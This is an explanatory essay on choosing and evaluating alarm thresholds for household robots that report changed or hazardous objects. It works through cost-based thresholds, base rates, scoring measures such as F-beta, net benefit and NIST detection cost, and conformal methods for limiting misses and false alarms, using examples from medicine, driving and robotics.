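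When hazards become rarer, an alarm needs stronger evidence, even if the harm from each miss and each false alarm stays the same. The National Academies' *The Optimal Criterion for Positivity in Screening* uses a hypothetical cancer test in which a missed cancer shortens life by half a year and a false positive by a tenth of that. If 10% of the people tested have the disease, the likelihood ratio needed is 0.9, and at the best threshold the test finds 80% of cancers with a false-positive rate of 17%. If only 1% have it, the ratio needed is 9.9, and at the best threshold the test finds 42% of cancers with a false-positive rate of 1%.

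People often keep the same threshold when a test is used in a new setting. Manufacturers set the thresholds of early HIV tests to suit the screening of donated blood, and kept them when clinics began using the tests to diagnose people. Infection rates ranged from about 30 per 100,000 among low-risk donors to 45,000 per 100,000 among visitors to methadone clinics. Swets and colleagues calculate that, if the costs of misses and false alarms stayed constant, the likelihood ratio needed to call a result positive should have ranged from about 3,000 for the low-risk donors to about 1 for the methadone clinic visitors.

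Collision warnings in cars have the same base-rate problem as Axelsson's break-in detector. Parasuraman, Hancock and Olofinboba (1997), in *Alarm Effectiveness in Driver-centered Collision-Warning Systems*, argue that collisions are so rare that even a good system can give mostly false warnings. Suppose, with invented figures, that one traffic situation in 100,000 is about to become a collision, and that the system warns in 99.9% of those and in 0.1% of the harmless ones. Only about 1% of its warnings are then genuine. The expected-cost rule still favours giving the warnings if a missed one does more harm than about 100 false ones, as it surely does. But Parasuraman and colleagues also point out that drivers dislike false warnings and that this can make the genuine ones less effective, which the rule doesn't take into account.

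The same problem occurs in aviation. Swets and colleagues mention an estimate that a luggage scanner detecting 95% of plastic explosives, with a false-positive rate of 5%, would have raised about 5 million false alarms for each real bomb. They also criticise airlines and other buyers of cockpit warning systems for specifying a high detection rate but no limit on false alarms.

### Different bars for a knife, a medicine bottle and a cushion

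The costs of errors can vary from case to case. In Elkan's credit card example, approving a fraudulent payment costs the bank the full amount, while refusing a legitimate one costs $20 in customer annoyance. Stopping a fraud brings a $20 benefit, and approving a legitimate payment earns a 2% profit. With those figures, the bank should refuse a $100 payment once the chance of fraud reaches about 15%, and a $2,000 payment once it reaches about 3%.

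The same reasoning gives each household object its own bar. The probability that a candidate is hazardous has two factors:

P(hazard) = P(changed) × P(hazardous, if changed)

All the figures in the next table are invented, and a needless entry again costs 1.

| Candidate | Cost if missed and hazardous | Bar | P(changed) | P(hazardous, if changed) | P(hazard) | List it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
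| Medicine bottle moved | 2,000 | 0.05% | 20% | 5% | 1% | Yes |
| Knife moved | 500 | 0.2% | 30% | 2% | 0.6% | Yes |
| Cushion moved | 10 | 9.1% | 95% | 0.5% | 0.48% | No |

The cushion has by far the strongest evidence of change but is the only object left out, so no threshold on the change score alone could produce this list. A single bar of 0.2% for every object would not keep the cushion out either. The costs and chances depend on what happened to the object as well as on what it is, so a cushion that has slid against a heater should be assigned a much lower bar and a much higher chance of harm.

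### Why raw change scores won't do

The rule needs calibrated probabilities, which match how often the predicted events happen. If a system gives many candidates a hazard probability of 1%, about one in 100 of them should prove hazardous. SceneDiff's weighted sum of cues is not a probability. The FOCUS warehouse robot estimates probabilities, but only for the first factor, whether the object changed.

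A system can rank candidates well and still be badly calibrated. Elkan notes that naive Bayes classifiers, a simple kind of statistical program, tend to give probabilities too close to 0 or 1 even when they rank cases correctly. For these classifiers, he advises finding the threshold by experiment instead of using the one from the formula. Vision-language models have a cruder version of this problem because they tend to give round confidence values, which are too coarse to separate a 0.1% chance of harm from a 0.4% chance. The knife's threshold lies between those two.

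Training data can distort the probabilities too. Because real hazards are rare, developers often train a classifier on roughly equal numbers of hazardous and harmless examples. Elkan gives a formula for correcting the output when the base rate changes, which multiplies the odds by the ratio of the new prior odds to the old. Suppose a classifier trained on a half-and-half set gives a candidate a 90% chance of being hazardous, or odds of 9 to 1. In the kitchen, where the prior odds are 1 to 3,999, the corrected odds are 9 to 3,999, a probability of about 0.22%, which is just above the 0.2% threshold. The correction assumes that hazards and harmless changes each look the same in the training set as they do at home.

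Checking calibration at such low probabilities takes a lot of data. Among 5,000 candidates with a true hazard probability of 0.2%, a tester would expect to find only ten hazards.

An unsure robot can also go back and look again. Doctors face a similar choice, and *The threshold approach to clinical decision making* (1980) derives two thresholds for it. The doctor withholds treatment below the lower threshold, treats at once above the upper one, and orders a test in between. Suppose a second look carries a penalty of 0.1 and always settles the question. If the penalty is 1 for a needless entry and 500 for a missed hazard, looking again has the lowest expected penalty for any hazard probability between 0.02% and 90%, which includes the knife's 0.6%. The medicine bottle is worth a second look too, since the penalty for missing it is even larger. The penalty for missing a hazardous cushion is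 only 10, so a second look is worthwhile only if the hazard probability is above 1%, and the cushion's is 0.48%. Real second looks take time and are sometimes wrong, so the true range would be narrower.

### Who knows what a miss costs?

The figure of 500 is invented, and real figures are hard to get. Herzog (2016) observes in *Misses vs. False Alarms in High-Stakes Decisions* that health care decision makers are often unable or reluctant to say how they weigh the two errors. Swets and colleagues note that no court has said how many safe people it would be right to detain in hospital to prevent the release of one violent patient. Experts who do give numbers can disagree widely. In a survey of medical directors of AIDS testing centres, 43% would advise a patient against pregnancy once the probability of infection passed 15%, while another 30% would wait until it reached 95%.

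Swets and colleagues reply that every threshold implies some ratio of costs, even when nobody states it. Stating the ratio at least lets people criticise and correct it. For a household robot, a developer could check the current setting by telling a family that it treats one missed hazard as equal to 2,400 needless entries and asking whether that sounds right. The answer need not be exact, but it matters because, in the kitchen, changing the cost of a miss from 500 to 5,000 raises recall from 72% to 94% and nearly triples the length of the report.

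### When needless entries have no fixed price

The rule also gives every needless entry the same weight, though some probably do less harm than others. *The influence of distraction and driving context on driver response to imperfect collision warning systems* (Lees and Lee) distinguishes false alarms, which go off at random and make no sense to the driver, from unnecessary alarms, which are triggered by a situation that the system classifies as hazardous but the driver does not. An entry about a pan handle sticking out over the edge of the hob may be unnecessary, but the resident can see why it is there, whereas an entry about a chair that isn't there gives the resident a reason to doubt the rest of the list.

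The harm from one false alarm can also depend on how many others there are. In *Effects of Single versus Multiple Warnings on Driver Performance*, Cummings, Kilgore and colleagues (2007) gave 40 people two simulator drives with 32 collision warnings each. Drivers correctly took no action on 98.3% of the false warnings when 8 of the 32 were false, but on only 60.7% when 24 were false, so each false warning was far more likely to cause needless braking or swerving.

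Both problems arise because the robot only lists a burner, and a person then decides whether to go and check. In *An experimental comparison of conservative versus optimal collision avoidance warning system thresholds*, Lehto, Papastavrou and colleagues treat a driver and a warning system as two decision makers on one team. In their model, the best threshold for the team generally differs from the one that would be best if the system decided alone.

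Each extra entry may also make the reader less attentive, as experience with alarms in other fields suggests, and its cost then includes the hazards the reader overlooks elsewhere on the list. Suppose that in the kitchen where a miss costs 50,000, each added entry lowers the chance of the resident acting on a listed hazard by one percentage point. About one report in 20 contains a hazard, so the extra entry costs 1 for the reading and about 0.01 × 1/20 × 50,000 = 25 for the lost attention. This raises the threshold for listing an entry from 0.002% to about 0.05%. Doubling the cost of a miss would also double the 25, leaving the threshold almost unchanged, so even a very high miss cost no longer justifies listing everything.

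## Which score shows whether one change report is safer than another?

Suppose two developers have each built a robot and set its threshold, and a buyer wants to know which robot writes safer reports. In an invented test, both robots report on the same 100 kitchen tasks, which leave 20 hazards in all. Each kitchen has 200 objects, so each robot judges 20,000 objects, 19,980 of them harmless.

| | System A | System B |
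|---|---|---|
| Hazards found | 19 of 20 | 16 of 20 |
| Needless entries | 1,500 | 200 |
| Hazard recall | 95% | 80% |
| Precision ("correct" = hazardous) | 1.3% | 7.4% |

System A finds three more hazards than the other system, but its readers go through 1,300 more needless entries. Any score that ranks the two systems implies how many needless entries are worth reading to find one more hazard, whether or not its users know that number.

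Accuracy, the share of objects judged correctly, can mislead badly because it implicitly treats a miss and a false alarm as equally bad. System A's accuracy is 92.5% and B's is 99.0%, but a robot that never reports a change gets 99.9%. Accuracy is still widely used. In *A Consequentialist Critique of Binary Classification Evaluation*, Flores, Schiff and colleagues (2025) used a language model to survey 2,610 papers from three machine learning conferences, and accuracy was the most common measure for yes-or-no classifiers at two of them.

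### F-beta

The F1 score gives precision and recall equal weight. F-beta adds a parameter, β, that shifts the weight towards recall:

F_β = (1 + β²) × precision × recall / (β² × precision + recall)

One practical advantage for change reports is that it doesn't require anyone to count the objects left off the list. A kitchen has no definite number of objects, since a drawer of spoons could count as one object or twenty.

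System B scores higher than System A on F1 (0.136 to 0.025) and on F2 (0.270 to 0.059), a common choice when recall matters more than precision. System A scores higher on Fβ only when β exceeds about 18, which few people would try.

F-beta can rank the worse system higher even when β² is set to the number of needless entries that do as much harm as one miss. Suppose that number is 400. A's errors then do as much harm as 1,900 needless entries and B's as much as 1,800, so B is better. But with β² = 400, A scores 0.80 and B scores 0.78. F-beta ranks systems by their weighted errors divided by the number of hazards they find, so A's extra finds help it twice, by reducing its misses and by increasing the number its errors are divided by.

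Van Calster, Collins and colleagues (2024), in *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions*, checked 32 measures for two properties. A measure should be "proper", so that a model with the wrong probabilities can't score better on average than one with the right ones. It should also either measure only statistical performance or weigh the consequences of errors consistently. F1 was the only measure with neither property.

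### Expected cost

A more direct method is to add up the costs of the errors:

Cost = C_miss × missed hazards + C_FA × needless entries

If a needless entry counts as 1 unit of harm and a miss as C_miss units, A's total is 1,500 + C_miss and B's is 200 + 4 × C_miss. A has the lower total only if a miss does more harm than 1,300/3, or about 433, needless entries.

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) uses a version of this formula to test software that decides whether a particular person is speaking in a recording. NIST (2024) gives its detection cost function as

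C_Det = C_miss × P_target × P_miss + C_FA × (1 − P_target) × P_FA

P_miss and P_FA are the error rates measured in the test, and P_target is an assumed base rate. With a miss cost of 500 and the test's own base rate of 1 in 1,000 objects, the cost per object is 0.100 for A and 0.110 for B. NIST then divides by the cost of whichever policy costs less, accepting everyone or rejecting everyone without using the recordings. For the kitchens, the better policy is to leave the report blank, which costs 0.5 per object, so A scores 0.20 and B scores 0.22. A score above 1 would mean the resident was better off without the report.

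Because P_target is separate from the measured error rates, an evaluator can replace the test's base rate with a realistic one. Testers have to stage hazards to get enough of them, which favours the more sensitive system unless someone corrects for it. The invented test has one hazard for every five tasks, while the kitchen in the earlier sections had one for every 20. At the kitchen's rate, 100 tasks would include only five hazards. A would find 0.75 more of them than B on average, but its readers would still face about 1,300 more needless entries. A would therefore score better only if a miss were weighted more than about 1,733 times as heavily as a needless entry.

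Someone has to choose the cost function's parameters, which *An Introduction to Application-Independent Evaluation of Speaker Recognition Systems* identifies as a limitation. NIST set both costs at 1 in 2020 and 2024, but it assumed a base rate of 5% in the 2020 challenge and averaged results for base rates of 1% and 0.5% in 2024. As a result, one percentage point of false alarms counted as much as 19 points of misses in 2020, and as much as 99 or 199 points in 2024, depending on the base rate.

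NIST also reports the cost at two thresholds. One is set from the error costs and the base rate before anyone sees the results, and the other is the threshold that turns out best in hindsight. A large gap between the two results suggests that the software separates voices well but that its scores are badly calibrated. If a developer of change reports publishes only the hindsight figure, readers see the performance at a threshold that no household could have known to choose.

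### Net benefit

In medicine, the usual form of this calculation is net benefit, which Vickers and Elkin (2006), in *Decision curve analysis*, introduced for comparing prediction models:

Net benefit = (true positives / n) − (false positives / n) × p_t / (1 − p_t)

Here n is the number of cases and p_t is the threshold probability, the lowest risk at which the decision maker would act. The last fraction is the weight given to a false alarm relative to a miss. At a threshold of 10% it is 1/9, so a miss counts as nine times as bad as a false alarm.

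Flores and colleagues show that net benefit ranks systems in the same order as expected cost, but the unit of net benefit is easier to grasp. In *A simple, step-by-step guide to interpreting decision curve analysis*, Vickers, van Calster and Steyerberg (2019) compare net benefit to a wine importer's profit, where true positives are the income and false positives are the spending in another currency. They also recommend comparing every model with treating everyone and treating no one, which for a robot would mean listing every object and listing none. The table gives the total net benefit for all 100 reports, so each figure means that the reports are as good as a set that found that many hazards and had no needless entries.

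| Cost of a miss (needless entry = 1) | A | B | Blank page | Every object listed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | −11 | 12 | 0 | −380 |
| 100 | 4 | 14 | 0 | −180 |
| 500 | 16.0 | 15.6 | 0 | −20 |
| 5,000 | 18.7 | 16.0 | 0 | 16.0 |
| 50,000 | 19.0 | 16.0 | 0 | 19.6 |

If a miss is given a weight of 50, system A has a lower net benefit than an empty report. At a weight of 50,000, listing all 200 objects after every task has a higher net benefit than either robot's reports, although no resident would accept such a list. This happens because net benefit, like the threshold rule, gives every needless entry the same weight.

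The buyer can use the table without knowing exactly how many entries are worth reading to catch one hazard. Vickers and colleagues give the example of a doctor who would do no more than ten biopsies to find one serious cancer, which implies a threshold of 10%. A developer could ask families how many entries they would read to catch one hazard. Their answers will differ, as doctors' do. Van Calster and colleagues describe an ovarian tumour model for which clinicians from several countries suggested thresholds between 5% and 40%. If the families' answers all lay between 50 and 300 entries, B would be the better choice for everyone, and if they all lay between 1,000 and 5,000, A would be.

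Flores and colleagues suggest averaging the cost over the range of cost ratios that people consider plausible. The Brier score, which is the average squared difference between the predicted probability and what happened, averages over all cost ratios. About 99% of its weight goes to cases in which a miss is less bad than 99 needless entries. They therefore derive a version that covers only the plausible range.

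### Recall at a fixed burden

Another way to compare systems is to hold the burden of false alarms on the reader constant and see which system finds more changes. Some robotics papers do this by reporting recall at a fixed false-positive rate. In Xu and colleagues' test of the FOCUS warehouse robot, the system found 81% of removals in the large warehouse, measured by voxels, at a false-positive rate of 10.4%, and 44% at a rate of 5%. A version that detected changes without editing its map found 61% at the same 5% rate. The two versions' F1 scores are closer, at 0.51 and 0.58, partly because each score comes from a different false-positive rate.

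The weakness is the choice of 5%. In the invented kitchen it meant about ten phantoms per report, but in a home with 2,000 unchanged objects it would mean 100. The rate also leaves out trivial changes, since those objects really did change. Fixing a minimum recall instead is no better justified. Van Calster and colleagues point out that requiring a model to find at least 90% of cancers, though it sounds reasonable, can lead to very different thresholds depending on how common cancer is and how well the model works.

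The free-response ROC curve, used in medical imaging, avoids some of these problems. A radiologist or a program may mark any number of suspicious spots on a scan, and the curve plots the share of tumours found against the average number of false marks per scan. The equivalent for change reports plots hazard recall against needless entries per report. System A has 95% recall with 15 needless entries, and System B has 80% recall with 2. A resident can picture 15 needless entries more easily than a rate of 7.5%, and the count includes trivial changes as well as phantoms.

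The curve also shows whether one system detects changes better than another or just has a lower threshold. If the bell curves from the previous section describe these systems too, d′ is about 3.1 for A and 3.2 for B. Lowering B's threshold until its reports had 15 needless entries would raise its recall to about 96%, slightly above A's. The systems the buyer is comparing therefore differ more in their thresholds than in their ability to detect changes.

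This is also why average precision can't show which report is safer. It covers every threshold, so a detector has the same average precision at A's setting as at B's, provided the tester scores all the candidates, not just the listed ones. Yet the family misses one hazard at one setting and four at the other. Van Calster and colleagues give a more extreme example. Dividing all the probabilities from the ovarian tumour model by 100 would leave its ranking measures unchanged, but even women at extremely high risk would be advised against advanced surgery.

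A free-response curve does not show which point on it is best, and its averages can be misleading. System A's average of 15 needless entries per report could come from 95 reports with 10 each and five with 110.

### Weighting hazards by severity

All the scores so far treat a lit burner and an open cupboard as equal. Severity-weighted recall gives each hazard a weight:

Severity-weighted recall = (sum of the weights of the hazards found) / (sum of the weights of all hazards)

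Suppose two of the 20 hazards are lit burners with a weight of 10 and the other 18 are minor hazards with a weight of 1, for a total weight of 38. If A's only miss is a burner and B's four misses are all minor, A scores 28/38, or 74%, and B scores 34/38, or 89%. Their plain recall was 95% and 80%. B scores higher than A for any burner weight above 4, so in this case the buyer only has to agree that a lit burner is more than four times as bad as an open cupboard.

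Weighted recall still ignores needless entries, so a robot that lists everything scores 100%. Expected cost can account for both severity and needless entries if each hazard has its own C_miss. If a missed burner costs 5,000 and a missed minor hazard costs 100, A's errors cost 6,500 and B's cost 600. The comparison now depends on a single burner, so results from small tests call for caution.

### Two scores with a price built in

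A competition on intensive-care alarms shows what happens when the organisers fix the price in advance. Clifford, Silva and colleagues (2015), in *The PhysioNet/Computing in Cardiology Challenge 2015*, collected 1,250 alarms for five life-threatening heart rhythms from monitors in four hospitals. At least two experts judged each alarm true or false. The 38 teams wrote programs that read the patient's signals and decided whether to suppress the alarm, and the organisers ran them on 500 hidden cases, 157 true and 343 false. The score counted a suppressed true alarm five times:

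Score = 100 × (TP + TN) / (TP + TN + FP + 5 × FN)

TP is the number of true alarms the program kept, FN the true alarms it suppressed, TN the false alarms it suppressed, and FP the false alarms it kept. Filip Plešinger's team won the event in which programs had to classify each alarm as it sounded. Sibylle Fallet's team won the event in which programs could also use the next 30 seconds of data. The last two rows of the table follow from the formula.

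| Program | True alarms kept | False alarms suppressed | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plešinger, immediate | 92% | 88% | 81.39 |
| Fallet, immediate | 94% | 77% | 76.11 |
| Plešinger, 30 seconds later | 95% | 88% | 84.96 |
| Fallet, 30 seconds later | 99% | 80% | 85.04 |
| Suppress nothing | 100% | 0% | 31.4 |
| Suppress everything | 0% | 100% | 30.4 |

The two leading scores in the second event are almost equal, but the programs make different errors. Across the whole test, there were about 218 false alarms for every 100 true ones. Given that many alarms, Fallet's program would silence one true alarm and let 44 false ones sound, while Plešinger's would silence five and let 26 sound. If a missed emergency were 100 times as bad as a false alarm, Plešinger's errors would be as bad as 526 false alarms and Fallet's as bad as 144.

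Clifford and colleagues wanted to punish missed emergencies especially harshly, but they don't derive the number five. The effective penalty also varies with the score, because FN appears only in the denominator. Near a score of 85, one more suppressed true alarm lowers the score as much as 4.4 more false alarms would, but near 31 it is equivalent to only about 2.3. That helps explain the last two rows, where a program that silences all 157 emergencies scores within a point of leaving the monitors alone.

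SafetyDetect, an early test of hazard reports for the home, scores a system by subtracting its wrong reports from its right ones. Mullen, Goyal and colleagues (2024), in *Don't forget to put the milk back!*, placed up to five hazards, such as spills, lit candles or medicine on the floor, in each of 1,000 simulated scenes. A language model read a text description of each object's location and classified the objects as normal, unsafe, unsanitary or unsafe for children. The model had no earlier scan for comparison, so the test measured hazard detection rather than change detection.

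| Language model | Hazards found | After subtracting wrong reports |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 96.0 | 90.5 |
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | 94.0 | 88.8 |
| FLAN-T5-Large | 81.3 | 51.2 |

The models are now old, but the lesson about scoring still holds. FLAN-T5-Large scores about 15 points below GPT-4 on detection alone and 39 points below it after the subtraction. Much of that larger gap comes from needless reports, which the first column doesn't count.

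The subtraction, though, counts only reports that are wrong for the particular household, such as a knife on the counter in a home without children, and not every false alarm. Mullen and colleagues could not track a general false-positive rate because the simulator's own rooms contained odd arrangements, such as objects stacked to make a new shape, which GPT-4 flagged as strange. They say they saw very few false positives, but give no count.

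Subtracting needless entries at equal weight would also fail on long lists. If every needless entry in the invented test were subtracted, A would score (19 − 1,500)/20, or about −74, and B would score −9.2, so the blank page would again score highest, at 0.

### How sure is a recall of 95%?

All these scores depend on the number of missed hazards, which is usually tiny. If a robot misses each hazard independently with probability m, its chance of finding all of 60 hazards is (1 − m)^60, which falls to 5% when m is about 4.9%. A robot that finds all 60 could therefore still have a miss rate of about one in 20, at 95% confidence. To show with the same confidence that its miss rate is no more than 1%, it would have to find 299 hazards out of 299.

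In the small warehouse, FOCUS found all 27 replaced objects and all 22 removed ones, but these results are still consistent with miss rates of up to 10.5% and 12.7%. In the large warehouse, it missed 26 of 82 replacements and 16 of 94 removals. The larger scene was probably harder, but the small warehouse also had too few changed objects to give strong evidence of a recall near 100%.

System A found 19 of the 20 hazards, which is compatible with a true recall anywhere from 75% to 99.9%, and B found 16, which is compatible with 56% to 94%. Testing both robots on the same hazards helps, because only the hazards that one found and the other missed help show which is better. Suppose A found everything that B found and three more. If the robots were equally good, three such differences would all favour the same robot one time in four, so the test is only weak evidence that A finds more hazards.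 Six differences, all in A's favour, would be much stronger evidence. The counts of needless entries, 1,500 and 200, are far more certain. The break-even figure of 433 is the difference between those counts divided by A's three extra hazards, so it is uncertain too. If A's real advantage were one hazard in 20, the figure would be 1,300.

*The BOSARIS Toolkit* (2013), a guide to software for evaluating speaker recognition, recommends Doddington's rule of 30, under which an error rate should be based on at least 30 errors. A robot that misses 5% of hazards would have to encounter 600 hazards to produce 30 misses. At one hazard in 20 tasks, that means 12,000 tasks, so testers have little choice but to stage hazards and then correct for the base rate. The rule also assumes independent trials. A buyer learns less from 60 hazards staged in three kitchens, with the same stove and lighting each time,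 than from 60 hazards in 60 homes.

### What an evaluation should publish

For medical models, Van Calster and colleagues recommend a measure of ranking, a calibration plot, net benefit over a range of thresholds, and a plot of the predicted probabilities for people with and without the disease. A change report needs a somewhat different set because its reader sees a list and the hazards are very rare.

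| What to publish | Reason |
|---|---|
| Hazards present and hazards found, as counts, with a 95% range | "95%" could mean 19 of 20 or 570 of 600 |
| Every missed hazard, with its severity and whether the robot ever saw it or scored it as a candidate | One burner can matter more than four cupboards, and no threshold can recover an object that was never a candidate |
| Needless entries per report, with phantoms and trivial changes separate, and the median and worst report as well as the average | Better sensing removes only phantoms, and an average can hide a few very long lists |
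| The threshold, and whether the developers fixed it before the test | A threshold chosen in hindsight makes the system look better than it will be at home |
| Hazard recall at several numbers of needless entries per report | A buyer can then tell a better detector from a lower threshold |
| The share of tasks with a hazard, in the test and as expected in homes | Staged hazards make a sensitive system look like better value than it is |
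| Net benefit for a range of miss costs, next to a blank page and a full list | Readers can apply their own price, and can see where the report is worse than none |
| A calibration plot, if the system gives hazard probabilities | The cost rule for thresholds works only if the probabilities are right |

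## Can the threshold be set from data, with a limit on misses or false alarms?

The cost rule for choosing a threshold requires a number for how bad a missed hazard is, which few people can give. A developer can instead set a limit, such as "list at most 5% of unchanged objects" or "miss at most 5% of hazards", and calculate the threshold from recorded scores. A limit on false alarms requires scores from unchanged objects, which are easy to collect. Scores from real or staged hazards, which are needed to limit misses, are harder to collect.

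### Replaying a tour in which nothing changed

The FOCUS warehouse robot gets examples of unchanged objects without collecting extra data, by replaying its first tour. The software compares the recording with the finished map as if the robot had returned for a second visit, so any sign of change comes from sensor noise or flaws in the map. It uses every other frame to estimate the expected noise for each object and the remaining frames to set the threshold.

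On a real visit, the robot declares a change as soon as an object's log-odds of change cross the threshold, so a brief spike is enough to produce a phantom. The calibration therefore records the highest log-odds that each object reaches during the replay and sets the threshold at a high quantile of these maxima. If the map held 200 objects and the developer accepted a 5% false-positive rate, only ten of the maxima would exceed the threshold. Xu and colleagues do not state which quantile they used.

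The log-odds build up over many frames. A robot that stops in front of a badly mapped box may record 100 nearly identical frames with the same flaw, and treating them as independent would turn a slight doubt into near certainty. FOCUS therefore groups frames by viewing direction and gives the nth frame from one direction a weight of √n − √(n−1). The first n weights add up to √n, so 100 frames from one side count as 10, while 25 frames from each of four sides count as 20. The software also caps the evidence from any single frame. Without the cap, a few unchanged objects reached extreme log-odds in the replay and raised the threshold for every object.

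Xu and colleagues tested the threshold on revisits to two simulated warehouses where nothing had changed, so any change detected was a false alarm. They compared FOCUS with Perceive-Semantix, their name for the software on Bogenberger and colleagues' office robot, and with DynamicGSG, which deletes an object from its map once a single frame looks too different from the expected view. DynamicGSG ran out of memory in the large warehouse. Precision and recall in the table were measured on separate revisits where objects had been replaced, and a detection counts as correct if the object had really been replaced.

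| System | Unchanged objects flagged, large | Unchanged objects flagged, small | Replacement precision and recall, large | Replacement precision and recall, small |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FOCUS | 3.2% | 10.3% | 39%, 68% | 73%, 100% |
| Perceive-Semantix | 14.6% | 33.8% | 8%, 22% | 19%, 22% |
| DynamicGSG | – | 55.9% | – | 20%, 56% |

For 200 unchanged objects, the two FOCUS rates would mean about 6 and 21 phantom entries. The revisits followed a different route from the first tour, so the threshold carried over to new views. But the same procedure gave one warehouse three times the false-positive rate of the other. Without the target quantile, a reader can't tell whether 10.3% was within the limit. A replay is also an easier test than a revisit, because the software built the map from that same recording.

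A change-free replay also leaves out the false alarms that real changes cause. When someone had removed objects, the share of unchanged objects flagged as changed rose to 7.9% in the large warehouse and 15.8% in the small one. Xu and colleagues explain that removing a box exposes sides of its neighbours that the robot never mapped, which then look changed.

On four recordings from a real warehouse, FOCUS needed no manual retuning and found 72% to 85% of the removed material, measured by voxels. Recall was lower overall than in simulation because errors in the robot's estimated position and in its depth camera spread out the scores of unchanged objects, which raised the calibrated threshold. When a threshold is set to limit false alarms in this way, worse sensor data leads to more misses.

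### A threshold from the shape of the scores

SceneDiff needs no calibration recording at all. Wu and colleagues use maximum-entropy thresholding, which Kapur, Sahoo and Wong published in 1985 as a way to separate the light and dark parts of a picture. The method sorts all the scores into bins and tries a cut between each pair of neighbouring bins. For every cut t, it adds up the entropy of the two groups, a measure of how evenly the scores in a group spread over its bins:

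H(t) = − Σ_below (p_i / P) log₂(p_i / P) − Σ_above (p_i / (1 − P)) log₂(p_i / (1 − P))

Here p_i is the share of all scores in bin i, and P is the share below the cut. The cut with the highest total becomes the threshold.

Suppose 100 image regions are sorted by score into six bins, which hold 50, 30, 10, 4, 3 and 3 regions from lowest score to highest. The totals for the five possible cuts are 1.69, 2.74, 2.92, 2.55 and 1.70. The third is the highest, so the method cuts after the third bin and treats the top ten regions as changed. It sets the same threshold whether exactly those ten regions changed, which makes the result perfect, or nothing changed and noise produced the same counts, which makes all ten false alarms.

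The method therefore can't guarantee any error rate, and it gives developers no setting for reducing misses. Its advantage is convenience. Wu and colleagues found that it worked about as well as the best fixed threshold they could pick with labelled data, although a hand-tuned threshold gave somewhat better pixel overlap. The method also can't correct misleading scores. When the lighting differed strongly between two videos, SceneDiff marked pillows and a quilt as changed, although nobody had touched them.

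### Limiting missed hazards

Conformal prediction, which Vladimir Vovk and others developed from the late 1990s, uses past cases to limit the chance of an error on the next one. *Conformal Risk Control* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2022) extends it to any loss that never rises as the system becomes more permissive. Missed hazards qualify because lowering a change report's threshold never removes an entry.

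The developer collects n calibration cases and picks the highest threshold that satisfies

[n / (n + 1)] × (average loss on the calibration cases) + B / (n + 1) ≤ α

where α is the limit and B is the largest possible loss. The second term allows for the next case going as badly as it can. The proof assumes that the calibration cases and the new one are exchangeable, meaning that every order in which they might have arrived is equally likely. The new case is then no more likely to be the worst of the n + 1 than any other.

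If the loss is 1 for a missed hazard and 0 for a listed one, the condition becomes (misses + 1) / (n + 1) ≤ α.

| Calibration hazards | Misses permitted at a 5% limit | Misses permitted at a 1% limit |
|---|---|---|
| 18 | No threshold qualifies | No threshold qualifies |
| 19 | 0 | No threshold qualifies |
| 100 | 4 | 0 |
| 500 | 24 | 4 |

With 100 hazards and a 5% limit on misses, the threshold is the fifth-lowest of the hazards' scores. Fewer than 19 hazards are too few to certify a 5% limit, even if none were missed, so the procedure lists every candidate.

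Testers can use the rule without knowing the base rate or how harmful a miss is, so they can stage hazards without correcting for how rarely those hazards occur at home. But the rule doesn't limit needless entries. In the invented kitchen, keeping misses to 5% produces about 28 entries per report, and keeping them to 1% produces about 63.

Sandireddy (2026) measured this trade-off for fire detection in *Calibrated Alarm Thresholds for Compact Fire and Smoke Detectors*, using two small public detectors and 4,306 test images, some with fire or smoke and some without. At a fixed threshold of 0.5, one detector missed 17.3% of the images with fire or smoke and the other missed 8.4%. He then set each detector's threshold by the conformal rule on half of the images, measured errors on the other half, and repeated this with 200 random splits.

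| Limit on misses | YOLOv8n: misses | YOLOv8n: false alarms | YOLOv5s: misses | YOLOv5s: false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 9.8% | 1.3% | 9.9% | 0.8% |
| 5% | 4.8% | 2.3% | 4.9% | 1.4% |
| 1% | 0.9% | 9.2% | 0.9% | 6.9% |

For the 5% limit, the typical threshold was 0.277 for one detector and 0.420 for the other, so no single threshold would have suited both. A robot that checked 100 harmless views a day would raise about two false alarms at the 5% limit and seven to nine at the 1% limit.

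The number of needless entries that come with a limit on misses also depends on what testers count as a hazard. *Weather Adaptive Autonomous Driving* (Taylor, Picón and Dhakal, 2026) describes a study that used the same approach to find nodules in lung scans, with a 10% limit on misses. The limit led to 2.25 false marks per scan when the test counted only nodules that at least three radiologists had marked, and 118 on a set with less agreement among the radiologists. Household hazards that people disagree about, such as a pan handle over the edge of the hob, might raise the number of needless entries in the same way.

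### Limiting the share of phantoms

A developer might prefer to promise that at most 10% of entries are phantoms. The basic form of conformal risk control can't guarantee this, because lowering the threshold may raise or lower the share of phantoms. Angelopoulos and colleagues prove that when a loss can rise or fall in this way, their procedure can exceed the limit by almost any amount. *Conformal Risk Control for Non-Monotonic Losses* (Angelopoulos, 2026) gives guarantees for some procedures with such losses, but an older method deals with phantoms directly.

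It starts by comparing each object's change score with the scores of n objects known not to have changed:

p = (1 + number of unchanged objects that score at least as high) / (n + 1)

The result is a conformal p-value. Listing every object with a p-value of 5% or less would keep the average false-positive rate at or below 5%, much as the FOCUS threshold aims to do. In a kitchen with 190 unchanged objects, that still allows about ten false alarms per report.

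The Benjamini-Hochberg procedure limits the false discovery rate instead, which here is the expected share of entries that are phantoms. It sorts the p-values of all m objects from smallest to largest, finds the largest k for which the kth p-value is at most k × α / m, and lists the first k objects. Suppose a shelf holds 20 objects, α is 10%, and the smallest p-values are 0.001, 0.004, 0.013 and 0.030, with the rest above 0.1. The limits for the first four are 0.005, 0.010, 0.015 and 0.020, so the procedure lists three objects. A plain 5% cut-off would also have listed the fourth.

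Bates, Candès and colleagues (2021), in *Testing for Outliers with Conformal p-values*, prove that the limit holds even though all the p-values share one calibration set. The guarantee is strongest when nothing has changed, because every entry is then a false alarm. In that case, a 10% limit means that at most one report in ten contains any entries, whereas the plain 5% cut-off would list about ten objects in every report.

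This precision lowers recall. With the kitchen detector of the earlier sections and plenty of calibration data, a 10% limit would cut the average report from 18.5 entries to about 6, but the share of changed objects listed would fall from 90% to just under 60%. One replay isn't enough calibration data. A replay of 200 unchanged objects can't give a p-value below 1/201, so in a kitchen with 200 objects the procedure would list nothing until at least ten of them scored higher than everything in the replay. Listing just one changed object would take scores from at least 1,999 unchanged objects.

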